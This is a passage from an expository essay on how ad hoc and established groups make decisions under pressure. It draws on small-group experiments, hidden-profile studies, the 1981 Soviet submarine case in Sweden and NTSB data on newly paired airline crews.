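Dennis, Easton and colleagues (1990), in *Ad hoc versus established groups in an electronic meeting system environment*, compared otherwise similar ad hoc and established groups in meetings that used linked computers. Both kinds of group communicated about the same amount in total and had similar levels of direct conflict, but members of ad hoc groups were more likely to "sugar-coat" negative comments. Members of established groups made more uninhibited comments and more comments about how the meeting should proceed.

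Softening a criticism can remove the information that makes it useful. If an engineer thinks a safety estimate is badly wrong but says only that it might deserve another look, the others have to guess whether she has found an error or is just being thorough. Longtime colleagues may know how to interpret her, but strangers probably don't, just as Kennedy could not tell what the Joint Chiefs meant by a "fair chance".

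In the ad hoc groups that Dennis and colleagues studied, more conflict went with worse meeting outcomes. Their abstract gives no corresponding correlation for the established groups, so even together with Hall and Williams's result, it does not show that conflict harms strangers and helps colleagues. It also omits the number of groups and the size of the correlation. Even a strong correlation would not show that conflict caused the worse outcomes, since people in a meeting that is going badly have more to argue about.

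The established groups did worse in some ways. Their members participated less equally and thought the group was less focused on the task. The established groups also varied significantly more than the ad hoc groups on virtually all measures, which Dennis and colleagues considered perhaps their most interesting result for future research. If decision quality varies in the same way, a leader who gives a crisis to an established group takes a bigger risk, because the result depends more on which group it is.

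### Why some new groups agree too soon and others deadlock

The experiments treat ad hoc groups as one category, but real ones fail in opposite ways. Hermann and colleagues explain this mainly by where the members' first loyalty lies and whether everyone has to consent. They distinguish four possible results of a discussion:

- **Deadlock:** the members cannot settle their differences and reach no decision.
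- **Dominant solution:** the group adopts the one option it has discussed from the outset, so the only alternative is to do nothing.
- **Subset solution:** one faction gets what it wants, while other members still prefer something else.
- **Integrative solution:** all members come to prefer an option that differs from at least some of their first choices, because of persuasion, a new idea or an acceptable compromise.

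They then propose three models of how groups deal with disagreement.

| Model | Members' first loyalty | Rule for deciding | Likely result | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrence: avoid conflict | The deciding group | None needed | Dominant solution | A leader or norms that invite dissent make an integrative solution more likely |
| Unanimity: resolve conflict | A department or other outside body | Everyone must agree | Deadlock or integrative solution | A broker and mutual respect make deadlock less likely |
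| Plurality: accept conflict | A department or other outside body | A sufficient share must agree | Subset solution | A respected minority with strong views makes deadlock or an integrative solution more likely |

How a group handles disagreement depends mostly on its members' primary group identity, meaning the group they care most about belonging to. If a president forms a task force from people he appointed, who care more about belonging to it than about any department, they are likely to accept the first plausible proposal, because an argument could damage the group or their own place in it. If each department sends a delegate instead, the delegates have little reason to protect the task force's harmony and good reason to defend their departments' positions. The group may never decide if each of them has a veto. Although both task forces are equally new, the appointees need someone to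 encourage objections, while the delegates need a broker, a member who repeatedly looks for a solution that meets everyone's concerns.

A leader can change the result even when the group's members stay the same. On 30 August 1938, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, proposed to keep Germany guessing about whether Britain would fight if it attacked Czechoslovakia. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain endorsed this at once. Only two members of the cabinet spoke unequivocally for an explicit warning, and nobody objected when Chamberlain declared the cabinet unanimous. But when Chamberlain proposed accepting Hitler's terms that September, Halifax opposed him. The cabinet then discussed several options and adopted a new one, a letter urging Hitler to negotiate, to be followed by a firm warning if he showed no willingness to compromise. Hermann and colleagues classify the August decision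 as a dominant solution and the September one as integrative.

The decision rule also matters. Under a majority rule, members can concentrate on the people closest to their own view and ignore the rest, whereas a unanimity rule makes them deal with everyone's reasons, which takes longer but may produce better ideas. Hermann and colleagues cite an experiment by Stasson and colleagues in which some groups, mainly those that had to agree unanimously, solved mathematical problems that none of their members had solved alone. A unanimity rule might therefore give strangers some of the inventiveness that Hall and Williams found in established groups, though results from maths problems may not apply to foreign policy crises.

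Unanimity has another drawback when a crisis lasts for weeks. Members who have worked hard to reach full agreement are reluctant to reopen the question, so they may be slow to notice that their decision is failing. Members who lost a vote are more likely to watch for signs of failure, but they can only help if the leader has kept them in the group.

A majority rule doesn't guarantee a decision either. In May 1967, the Israeli cabinet argued through the night over whether to attack Egypt and then divided evenly. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol called a break of a few hours. During the break, messages arrived from Washington that warned against unilateral action and gave hope of an international naval force. This new information broke the deadlock by leading Eshkol and several others to switch to favouring delay.

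Hermann and colleagues also expect a majority to concede more to a minority when the same people will have to decide other matters together later. Members of an ad hoc group don't expect to decide anything else together, so under majority rule the larger faction should be more willing to override the smaller one. This seems to conflict with Hall and Williams, whose ad hoc groups compromised. Perhaps strangers without an agreed rule split the difference because it is the easiest way to finish. In government, the group may break up but its members' departments still have to deal with each other, so a delegate who overrides another department may need its help later.

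### A Soviet submarine in Swedish waters

On 28 October 1981, Swedish officials discovered a Soviet submarine stuck on rocks in a restricted military area on Sweden's coast. Over the next week, two ad hoc groups dealt with the submarine and reached their decisions very differently.

The first group met at the Foreign Ministry on the morning of 29 October. The ministry's permanent under secretary chaired it, and the members included other diplomats, defence officials and the supreme commander of the armed forces. The ministry's expert on international law opened with a briefing and recommended a course of action so convincingly that the group did not fully explore the alternatives. The chairman and two other members then took the recommendation to the prime minister and foreign minister, who accepted it. Hermann and colleagues classify this as a dominant solution. The Soviet Union at first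 seemed ready to accept the Swedish demands.

Then Swedish specialists, measuring from outside the hull, detected radiation and concluded that the submarine might be carrying nuclear weapons. Sweden asked to inspect its torpedo tubes. The Soviet government refused and built up its naval forces just outside the restricted waters. On the evening of 4 November, the prime minister convened a second ad hoc group, which included his foreign minister, the permanent under secretary, military officers and the leaders of the two main opposition parties.

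Some members of this group wanted to hold the submarine until the Soviets allowed an inspection. Others thought this would escalate the crisis dangerously, and preferred to ignore the possible weapons and tow the submarine out to sea. Swedish foreign policy had a strong norm of consensus, so neither side could simply outvote the other. The group agreed that Sweden would tow the submarine to international waters without inspecting it, but would also send a strong protest and publicly condemn the Soviet Union for entering Swedish waters with a submarine that probably carried nuclear weapons.

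Hermann and colleagues explain this decision with their unanimity model. The members came from separate ministries, the military and rival parties, so their first loyalties lay outside the group. They disagreed at the start and needed everyone's consent. Under these conditions, the model predicts either deadlock or an integrative solution, and an integrative solution is more likely if the group has a broker and its members respect each other. The group's compromise fits this prediction, but Hermann and colleagues had no direct evidence of a broker. They inferred one partly from the compromise itself, and they inferred mutual respect from the group's composition. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, because the compromise can't confirm an explanation of itself.

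The first meeting is harder to fit to the simple version of the theory. Its members also came from different departments and were subject to the same norm of consensus, so one would expect open disagreement. Hermann and colleagues say that an early recommendation from an expert, a lawyer, steered the group away from it, apparently with the chairman's support. Newgroup syndrome also predicts deference to an apparent expert, but the members may have thought the lawyer was right. As Hermann and colleagues acknowledge, a group reaches the same dominant solution whether its members privately agree or hide their doubts, so the result alone doesn't show which happened.

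The November compromise also shows why this theory is hard to compare with Hall and Williams's experiment. Hermann and colleagues count both an acceptable compromise and a newly invented solution as integrative, whereas Hall and Williams treated compromise and invention as opposite reactions to conflict. The Swedish decision had elements of both. It combined existing proposals, but the two sides cared about different things, so each could get much of what it wanted. Those worried about nuclear weapons got a public accusation, and those worried about escalation got the submarine out of Swedish waters. That is better than sending five crews to each district in the flood example. But Sweden gave up the inspection that might have settled whether there were nuclear weapons on board.

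### How far students and trainees resemble senior officials

Dennis and colleagues define the ad hoc groups in most experiments as randomly assembled people with no history and no future together. Few crisis groups are that new. The Swedish under secretary sat in both meetings, and many of the others presumably knew each other at least by reputation. A laboratory comparison may therefore exaggerate how much newness harms groups of officials. But an experiment's established groups may have worked together for only weeks, so the comparison could also understate the effects of years of shared work.

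Experiments with students leave out most of the pressure that produces deadlock, because students don't have to justify concessions to a minister, as delegates do. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how primary group identity works. Officials also have more practice at negotiating than most students, which might help them find new options or might make splitting the difference a habit. Skill can matter separately from how well members know each other, and Hall and Williams went on to study the effects of training in 1970.

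Another difference is that Hall and Williams could score their groups for accuracy, but the Swedish ministers' decision to let the submarine go had no known correct answer, because it was a judgement about which risks to accept. Agreeing to the compromise also made it harder for the opposition leaders to attack afterwards, a benefit that an accuracy score would not measure. The warning against compromise therefore applies most directly to factual questions that arise during a crisis, such as whether the exiles at the Bay of Pigs could have retreated to the mountains.

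## How strangers pool what they know

A group can get a factual question wrong even when nobody is afraid to speak. The facts everyone knows may favour a poor option, while the facts that favour a better one are scattered among the members. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts that each holds alone. Crisis groups probably face this problem often, since leaders pick people from different departments for their different knowledge.

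### A worked example

Stasser and Titus (1985) describe a simple case in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Three people must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing. Everyone knows all four facts for B and the same one fact for A. Each person also knows two facts for A that the others don't.

Suppose an engineer, a doctor and a transport officer must choose between a stadium and a school as the site for a field hospital after an earthquake. All three know that the stadium is larger, and that the school is closer to the injured and has a kitchen, more toilets and a store of blankets.

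| Member | Facts for the stadium | Facts for the school | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Larger; sound structure; working generator | Closer; kitchen; toilets; blankets | School, 4 to 3 |
| Doctor | Larger; doors wide enough for stretchers; cold storage for medicines | The same four | School, 4 to 3 |
| Transport officer | Larger; open road; space for helicopters | The same four | School, 4 to 3 |
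| All three together | Seven different facts | The same four | Stadium, 7 to 4 |

If they vote immediately, they will all choose the school, and each will have judged correctly from what he or she knows. Sharing all their facts would change their minds, because each would learn four new facts in favour of the stadium and none in favour of the school.

In a real crisis, some facts matter more than others. A stadium with a cracked roof would be a bad choice even if many helicopters could land there. The "best" option in a hidden profile is also best only given what the members collectively know. If none of them knows that the stadium is about to flood, they can share everything and still choose badly.

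### Why groups keep to what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus tested whether groups would choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities, B and C had four each, and all three had the same number of faults. Students read descriptions of the candidates on their own, then met in groups of four to choose one.

When every member had read the full descriptions, 83 percent of the groups chose A. When the experimenters divided the information so that most members saw few of A's good qualities, only 18 percent chose A, even though the members of each group together still had all the facts. The experimenters had told the students that others in their group might have information they lacked.

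Discussion mostly strengthened the members' first impressions. In the groups whose information favoured B, 61 percent of members preferred B before the discussion and 75 percent did afterwards. They also remembered more of the winner's good qualities afterwards, most of which they had already read about, but not significantly more of its faults.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out A's merits, so they arranged the facts in some groups to split members between B and C. Only 12 percent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups that leaned towards B, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the seven groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred it from the start. Two departments in a crisis group could therefore argue hard over their favourite plans and still overlook a third that is better than both.

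Probability explains part of this. Suppose each member of the hospital group has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows. A fact known to all three has a 66 percent chance of coming up (1 − 0.7³), while a fact known to one person has only a 30 percent chance. The engineer would prefer the stadium only if she heard at least two of the four stadium facts she lacks. If members mention facts independently, that happens only about 35 percent of the time.

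Her real chances are probably worse because people don't choose what to mention at random. According to Stasser and Titus, members more easily recall facts that fit their current preference and expect one another to argue for the option they prefer. The doctor, who also leans towards the school, has little reason to bring up the stadium's cold storage.

Listeners' reactions also affect which facts get repeated. According to the National Communication Association, an American scholarly society, listeners cannot confirm a fact that only the speaker knows, so they may respond with little enthusiasm, and the speaker may not repeat it. They respond better to facts that everyone knows. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, a review article, adds that members seem more capable to one another when they mention shared facts. Experts, leaders and other high-status members have less need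 to impress anyone, and they raise more unshared facts than others do. Few people in a group of strangers have a reputation to rely on, so they may favour shared facts more strongly.

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, also list information overload among the causes, since people may have too many facts to remember. Even groups that share every fact may fail, because people tend to give more weight to facts that support what they already think. One set of experiments suggests that almost half of such groups would fail for this reason.

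Professional training does not remove the problem. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, asked three-person teams of physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. The physicians were more likely to mention information they all had than information only one of them had, and they mentioned the shared information earlier.

How a group understands its task can make a large difference, however. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave student groups a murder mystery with the clues divided among the members. They told some groups that the evidence was sufficient to identify the murderer and others that it was not. Of the groups told it was sufficient, 67 percent found the murderer, compared with 35 percent of the others. People probably keep looking for missing information when they believe a question has an answer,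 and settle for agreement when they think it is a matter of opinion. A crisis leader could therefore separate factual questions, such as whether a road is open, from the judgement about what to do.

### Friends and strangers with the same mystery

Unlike these experiments, *Group Composition and Decision Making* (Gruenfeld, Mannix and colleagues, 1996) compared friends with strangers, using Stasser and Stewart's murder mystery. Each group consisted of three friends or acquaintances, three strangers, or two people who knew each other and a stranger. In some groups every member read all the clues, while in others each member had several clues that nobody else had.

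*Group identification drives brain integration for collective performance* (2025) uses a later version of this type of puzzle, with 24 clues about three suspects. Six clues point to each suspect, and three more help to clear each of the two innocent ones. Every member reads the same 18 clues, plus two private ones. The shared clues point to an innocent suspect, so the members have to combine their private clues to find the murderer.

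Gruenfeld and colleagues found that groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the murderer when everyone had all the clues. When critical clues were divided among the members, groups of three acquaintances and mixed groups were both more likely to identify the murderer than groups of strangers were.

One explanation for the reversal is that the groups worked differently. Strangers used an "aggregation strategy", combining the conclusions members had already reached, much as a vote does. Groups with familiar members pooled their information instead. Pooling takes longer and can feel rude, since someone has to ask what another person's conclusion is based on.

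Combining people's conclusions works well if most of them are right. If three people judge independently and each has a 70 percent chance of naming the right suspect, the majority will be right about 78 percent of the time. But if the clues are misleading and each person has only a 20 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 10 percent of the time. Majority voting strengthens whatever tendency the members already have. Stasser and Titus found a similar pattern among people with full information, 67 percent of whom preferred candidate A before discussion, while 83 percent of their groups chose A.

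This is a better explanation for why strangers did badly when the clues were divided among them than for why they did best when everyone had the same clues. Perhaps friends who all had the right evidence sometimes talked each other out of a correct answer, while strangers didn't challenge each other's conclusions.

The result suggests that new groups use facts nearly as well as established ones if every member can read everything that matters beforehand. Kennedy's advisers couldn't do this before the Bay of Pigs, because the CIA's briefers collected their papers at the end of each meeting. Circulating the papers would have helped the advisers use the facts in them, but it would not have brought out the doubts that advisers kept to themselves. Circulating papers also helps less in a fast crisis, when members may have no time to read and much of what a specialist knows is not written down.

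### When the newcomer has the missing facts

Gruenfeld and colleagues' mixed groups did well when each member had some of the unique clues, but this may not mean that a single stranger does little harm when one person has them all. A newer experiment tested groups in which the newcomer had all the missing information.

Sydney Phlegar and colleagues published the study in *Communications Psychology* in June 2026. As the news site Silicon Canals describes it, two people spent five minutes in a text chatroom discussing what makes a good airline pilot, while a third watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot job. The notes they all had made one applicant look the weakest, but one member had extra information that made that applicant clearly the best.

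Of the 370 teams, 28.7 percent chose this applicant when one of the original pair had the extra information, but only 15 percent did when the newcomer, who had arrived five minutes late, had it. In a separate test, 75 percent of people who had all the information thought this applicant was the best, so most teams failed in both conditions.

The experimenters also told members, at random, that they had scored high or low on a fake test of insight into people. Teams chose correctly 23.5 percent of the time when a supposed high scorer had the key information and 16.0 percent when a low scorer did. The difference was too uncertain to establish an effect, so it is unclear whether giving a newcomer general prestige would help.

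These results should be treated with caution because the researchers did not register their hypotheses in advance and all the teams typed instead of talking. The newcomer was also the only person outside an existing pair, so the effect may come from being alone as much as from being new. No team started without the five-minute chat, so the experiment cannot show whether three complete strangers would have done better. The result is still worrying for crisis groups, which often call in a specialist after the first meeting because the original members don't know enough.

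### Knowing who knows what

Familiar groups may pool facts more easily partly because their members know whom to ask. This shared knowledge of which member knows what is called transactive memory. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first analysed it, mainly in couples. One partner might remember birthdays while the other remembers when the insurance is due, and each can use what the other remembers as long as they know what the other keeps track of.

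Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, tested whether work groups benefit from training together. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups of three or individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained in a group worked with the same people again, while those who had trained alone worked in new groups.

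The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues then checked videotapes of the groups for three signs of transactive memory: members specialised in remembering different parts of the procedure, worked together smoothly and trusted each other's knowledge of radios. They concluded that training together helped mainly by developing transactive memory.

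Training together might also help because people come to like each other more or learn how to work in groups generally. Further experiments from the same laboratory make these explanations less likely. Groups did not gain the same benefit from a team-building exercise, or from training in one group and then moving to another. Members seem to have benefited most from what they had learned about particular people, and they lost that benefit when they had to work with others.

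In a review, Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that groups with stronger transactive memory consistently performed better in later laboratory and field studies. The field results are harder to interpret, because doing well may also lead a team to trust its members' expertise more. Radio assembly is also a fairly easy setting for transactive memory, because the task is fixed and members can practise it. In a crisis, nobody may know which knowledge will matter until the group needs it.

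### Announcing expertise on the first day

A crisis group rarely has a week to train together, but a leader can tell its members who knows what in a few minutes. Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum tested whether this helps in 1995 by giving three-person groups a murder mystery to solve. Each member received extra clues about one suspect. When the experimenters told the whole group which member had extra clues about which suspect, the groups discussed more of the clues that only one member had and found the murderer more often. Telling members privately about their own speciality did not have the same benefit.

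The difference suggests that listeners need to know about a member's expertise as much as the expert does. If the others know that Anna has extra information about the gardener, they can ask her about him and have a reason to believe what she says, even when they cannot check it. If only Anna knows this, she still has to interrupt the discussion with a fact nobody asked for.

Richard Moreland and Larissa Myaskovsky applied the idea to radio assembly in 2000. They trained some people individually, then told them in writing how good each member of their new group was at different parts of the task. These groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, and better than groups whose members had trained individually and received no such information. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for ad hoc groups, because the written information provided much of the benefit of shared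 experience.

The experimenters had tested everyone's skills, so the written descriptions were unusually accurate and fitted the task exactly. A crisis leader would normally have only job titles. People can infer roughly what to ask a "head of network security", but not whether that person has worked on the affected system or took the job last month. A more useful introduction would include what each person has checked personally and what they are relying on others for.

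Phlegar and colleagues gave their high scorers prestige, but a group cannot tell from someone's high score on a general test what to ask them. So a leader should probably introduce a late arrival by saying what she knows that the group lacks, and then ask her for it.

### Specialists from different departments

The broadest evidence on information sharing comes from *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), a meta-analysis that combines the results of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that shared more information generally performed better, with a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only some members had, and 0.32 for talking openly in general.

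These figures do not show how much familiarity helps. Studies of unshared facts mostly used ad hoc groups, while studies of openness relied more on existing teams. Those teams often rated their own openness, and people who know their team did well may remember it as more open than it was. The correlation was only 0.21 in the eight studies with objective measures such as profit or a score in a computer simulation.

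Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared less information when their members differed more from one another, and when fewer members could have found the right answer alone. Both conditions apply to a group of specialists from different departments, so it is the least likely to share even though it has the most to gain. They point out this problem for emergency-response teams in particular.

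In a 2009 experiment by Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale, groups performed better with a newcomer from a different social group than with one from their own, so choosing similar people would be a mistake. The groups with outsiders were less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively. The newcomers' own ideas did not account for the improvement, but an outsider may make the others examine their views more carefully. A comfortable meeting is therefore weak evidence that members have shared what they know.

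Structuring the discussion is a more promising remedy. In the meta-analysis, structure had a correlation of 0.41 with how much information groups shared. The structure could be as simple as an instruction to discuss all the information before deciding, or a format that made everyone take part, and strangers can use either in their first meeting.

The order of the discussion may also matter. Uitdewilligen and Waller (2018), in *Information sharing and decision-making in multidisciplinary crisis management teams*, studied twelve teams. According to the website Psych Safety, they filmed the teams during a simulated emergency at the Port of Rotterdam, in which vehicles had crashed and were leaking chemicals. Fire, police and medical officers each knew part of the situation. The order in which teams shared information predicted how well they did, but the total amount they shared did not. Twelve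 teams are too few for a firm conclusion, but Stasser and Titus's explanation also suggests that order could matter, because members who already prefer an option more easily recall the facts that support it.

For the hospital group, this means nobody should name a preferred site at the start. Each specialist would first say what their department knows about both sites, including anything the others are unlikely to have heard. Someone would write the facts where everyone can see them, so that an unfamiliar fact is not forgotten if nobody responds to it. An earlier vote would mostly reflect how many people had read the same four facts about the school.

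Specialists may also need time to understand each other's words. Reagans, Burt and Liu (2026) studied new teams that had to identify symbols, and measured how much of their communication was specialised shorthand. Teams that used more shorthand gained more shared language from the same amount of experience. The researchers argue that explicit jargon helps because members know they have agreed on its meaning. But departments bring their own jargon, and the same word can mean different things in each, so a crisis group may have to settle a few terms before it can combine facts.

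Some facts never reach the group because the department that holds them does not think the decision belongs to it. Kalkman, Kerstholt and Roelofs (2018), in *Crisis response team decision-making as a bureau-political process*, ran an experiment with eight crisis teams whose members represented different organisations. Members claimed some decisions for their own organisation and made them alone. The team discussed a decision only when others rejected such a claim or nobody made one. Deciding alone saves time when one organisation has all the relevant facts. But if the doctor in the hospital group claims the choice of site as a medical matter, she will choose the school without hearing about the generator or the road.

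## Catching each other's errors: newly paired airline crews and other teams

After a group chooses a plan, someone will make mistakes in carrying it out. The harm often depends on whether a colleague notices and speaks up in time. Airline crews are useful for studying whether people who know each other catch each other's errors more reliably, because airlines constantly pair trained pilots who have never met, and investigators reconstruct in detail what each pilot did before an accident.

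An airline cockpit usually has two pilots, a captain with final responsibility for the flight and a lower-ranking first officer. One flies while the other monitors the flight path, the aircraft's systems and their colleague's actions. They normally swap these jobs after each flight, so a first officer checks a superior's work on about half of all flights.

### Errors that nobody challenged

In 1994, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*. It covers all 37 of the NTSB's major investigations of American airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 that cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. NTSB staff identified 302 separate errors in the accident files, between 3 and 19 per accident.

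Seventy of the errors were failures to monitor or challenge another crew member's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In one example, a captain continued a landing in poor visibility below the minimum height for deciding whether to break it off, and the first officer did not object. The NTSB had cited 90 percent of the unchallenged errors as causing or contributing to the accident.

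First officers had particular trouble challenging a captain's failure to change plans when the situation called for it. The crews made 51 errors of judgement that the NTSB called tactical decision errors, and nobody challenged 28 of them. Of those 28, 20 were failures to act.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the agency that regulates American airlines, suggests why. If a captain forgets to switch on the transponder, which identifies the aircraft to air traffic controllers, the first officer can point this out and nobody will argue. But whether an approach has become too unstable to continue is a matter of judgement. The first officer has to decide that the captain is wrong, pick a moment to speak, and risk appearing to challenge the captain's authority. A captain's failure to act also gives no clear signal that it is time to speak, so the first officer may wait a few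 more seconds, hoping the captain will correct the problem.

A first officer who has flown with a captain for a month may know that the captain welcomes corrections, or always breaks off a bad approach rather late. On their first flight together, the first officer can only guess, and so may wait before speaking up. Kennedy's advisers had similar reasons to wait before the Bay of Pigs invasion.

### How much more often new pairs crashed

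For fewer than half of the accidents, investigators had recorded whether the captain and first officer were new to each other. The two were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 accidents where this was known (73 percent), and on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 where that was known (44 percent).

To interpret these percentages, we need to know how often pilots are new to each other on ordinary flights. The NTSB asked four airlines how long, on average, two pilots stayed paired during a randomly chosen month of 1993. If a pair makes *n* flights together on average, about one flight in *n* is a pair's first together. The NTSB assumed that new pairings are spread randomly over time.

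| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with data | 44% | 73% |
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | Not available |

If all airlines scheduled their crews like the small passenger airline, 105 of every 1,000 flights would be a pair's first and 895 would not. The accidents divide 7 to 9 between these two groups, so the accident rate on first flights would be about 7 times the rate on other flights (7/105 divided by 9/895).

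In general, if *p* is the share of all flights that are first flights, the ratio of the two accident rates is

(7/9) ÷ (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With the first major airline's 2.8 percent, this gives about 27. The NTSB's figures therefore imply an accident rate 7 to 27 times higher on a pair's first flight than on later flights, and 6 to 38 times higher on their first day than on later days. The risk was still tiny. From 1986 to 1988, a passenger on a U.S. airline had roughly a one in 5.6 million chance of dying on any given flight.

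The size of these multiples is very uncertain. For 21 of the 37 accidents, the NTSB had no data on whether the pilots were flying together for the first time, and investigators may have been more likely to note that pilots were strangers than that they had flown together before. But missing records alone cannot explain the whole difference. Even if the pilots had flown together before in all 21 cases, first flights would account for 7 of the 37 accidents, and the rate would still be about 2 to 8 times higher.

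The sample is also very small. Seven of the 16 accidents happened on first flights, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 70 percent. The comparison figures come from only four airlines in a single month, after the last of the accidents, and the airlines that had accidents may have scheduled their crews differently. If these errors all exaggerated the difference, little of it might remain.

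Even a real difference would not show that unfamiliarity caused the accidents. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job. A new first officer is also new to most captains, so inexperience could produce both the errors and the high number of first flights. Of the 31 accident flights with delay data, 17 were running late. Airlines may have to form new pairs at short notice on disrupted days, when pilots are also in more of a hurry.

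Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, examined 50 later accidents, from 1991 to 2010. In 25 of the 46 with data, the accident was on the first day of the crew's current pairing. In 11 of 24, the pilots had never been paired before. Boss and colleagues concluded that accident rates were higher when crews were less familiar, but their data cannot support this because they had no figures for ordinary flights. On a two-day trip, for instance, half the days are first days.

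Boss and colleagues' study allows a more useful comparison because it includes accidents in which the NTSB did not cite the pilots' performance. If new pairs crash more because they miss each other's errors, new pairs should be more common in accidents blamed partly on the pilots than in the others. The study found no significant difference. The share of accidents on the first day of a pairing was almost identical in the two groups.

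This weakens the claim that unfamiliarity causes crashes but doesn't refute it. With so few accidents, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. Familiar pilots might also be better at saving an aircraft after a mechanical failure, which would make new pairs more common in both groups.

### Rank as another reason for silence

In 30 of the 37 accidents the NTSB studied, the captain was flying and the first officer was monitoring. Pilots usually take turns flying, so the expected share is only about half.

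Becker and Ayton (2024), in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents*, found the same imbalance in 841 accidents and serious incidents worldwide from 2000 to 2020. Significantly more of them happened, and more people died, when the captain was flying, despite decades of crew resource management training, which teaches pilots to work together and speak up. Most of the events involved airworthy aircraft and no prior emergency.

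Becker and Ayton's results fit two explanations. First officers may hesitate to correct a superior, and captains may be overloaded when they fly and command the aircraft at the same time. In an earlier simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring, which supports the workload explanation.

Becker and Ayton also describe a simulator experiment by Behrend and Dehais that gives some support to the idea that rank matters. Sixty-two airline pilots faced a landing with a tailwind that should have made them break off the approach, and only about half did. Among pilots at the controls, rank made no significant difference. Among monitoring pilots, captains called off the landing significantly more often than first officers. Captains typically have more experience, so rank may not be the only reason for this difference.

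If first officers keep quiet mainly because of rank, a few more weeks with the same captain may not help much. They might even learn that this captain dislikes corrections. A crisis group has the same problem when its leader proposes the plan, because everyone assigned to check it is then checking a superior's work.

But rank does not seem to explain the NTSB's result about first flights. Many captains choose to fly the first leg with a new first officer, so the NTSB checked whether this habit had produced the overlap between first flights and accidents with the captain flying. Among accidents with data on familiarity, 5 of the 12 with the captain flying were first flights, as were 2 of the 3 with the first officer flying. These numbers are tiny, but there is no sign in them that captains were flying because the crews were new.

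### Tired crews who had flown together

An experiment avoids some of the problems with accident records, because every crew can face the same situation. *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3* (Foushee, Lauber and colleagues, 1986) describes an experiment run for NASA to find out how fatigue affects pilots. Twenty volunteer crews flew a realistic trip in a simulator, with routine work at first and then an unexpected mechanical fault that gave them a lot to do.

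Half the crews came to the simulator within two or three hours of finishing three days of intensive short flights. The other half had been off duty for at least three days. The crews that came straight from work were significantly more tired, as expected, but an expert observer generally rated their performance significantly better on matters relevant to safety. They also communicated more.

These pilots were tired after three days of duty, but they had also just been flying together. According to the NTSB's summary of the study, crews who had recently flown together performed significantly better than those who had not, and in particular made fewer serious errors.

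Fatigue cannot explain this advantage, since it should make performance worse. Recent practice might explain it, because pilots who have just spent three days taking off and landing are well rehearsed in the procedures, whoever sat next to them. To separate practice from familiarity, an experimenter would need a group of pilots who had flown just as much in the previous three days, but with other people. The radio-assembly experiments made a similar comparison, and the results favoured familiarity. Familiarity is therefore a plausible explanation for the pilots too, though building a radio differs a lot from handling a mechanical fault in flight.

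The extra communication may partly explain why familiarity helped. A pilot can notice a colleague departing from the plan only if he knows the plan. If the captain says she will stop descending at 3,000 feet, the first officer can tell at 2,900 that something is wrong, without first having to work out whether she meant to go lower.

### Later studies of pilots

In *Crew Familiarity* (2006), Thomas and Petrilli studied ordinary flights, which do not appear in accident records. Observers watched 154 flights at a commercial airline, and in 31 percent of them the pilots had not flown together recently. These crews made errors at a higher rate than familiar crews, and made different kinds of errors, but they were not significantly worse at managing them. Crews that managed errors well tended to have good non-technical skills, such as communication and decision-making, and familiarity had no significant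 effect on these skills.

Thomas and Petrilli were too reassuring when they concluded that their data did not support the idea that unfamiliar crews are riskier. If unfamiliar crews make six errors in the time that familiar crews make four, and both catch half, the unfamiliar crews miss three errors and the familiar crews miss two, even though both are equally good at catching them. Whether this difference matters depends on how serious the errors are. Observers on 154 ordinary flights would also be very unlikely to see the rare combination of errors that ends in a crash.

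Judging by their results, familiarity may prevent errors more than it helps pilots catch them, perhaps because the pilots can predict each other's actions and have fewer misunderstandings. That would also fit the NASA result, since the crews with fewer serious errors may have made fewer rather than caught more.

Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, tested 17 US Air Force tanker crews on a simulated mission with an in-flight emergency. Nine were fixed crews, whose members the Air Force had paired indefinitely. The other eight were formed crews, which stay together for a short time and then break up. The fixed crews made more minor errors, averaging 4.4 per mission compared with 2.6 for the formed crews. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in how well their members worked together.

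Barker and colleagues suggested that performance may decline when crew members know each other too well. Familiar crew members might skip a routine announcement because each assumes that the other already knows, while newly paired ones follow standard procedure because they have no other shared way of working. The evidence for this is rather weak, since the researchers compared several measures across few crews and the difference could be due to chance. Fixed crews may also have learned which small departures from procedure are harmless.

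The NASA crews had flown together recently, whereas the tanker crews were permanent, so both results could be right. A few days together might teach pilots to anticipate each other, and a much longer time might make them careless. But these two small experiments can't show when the improvement stops, or whether it does.

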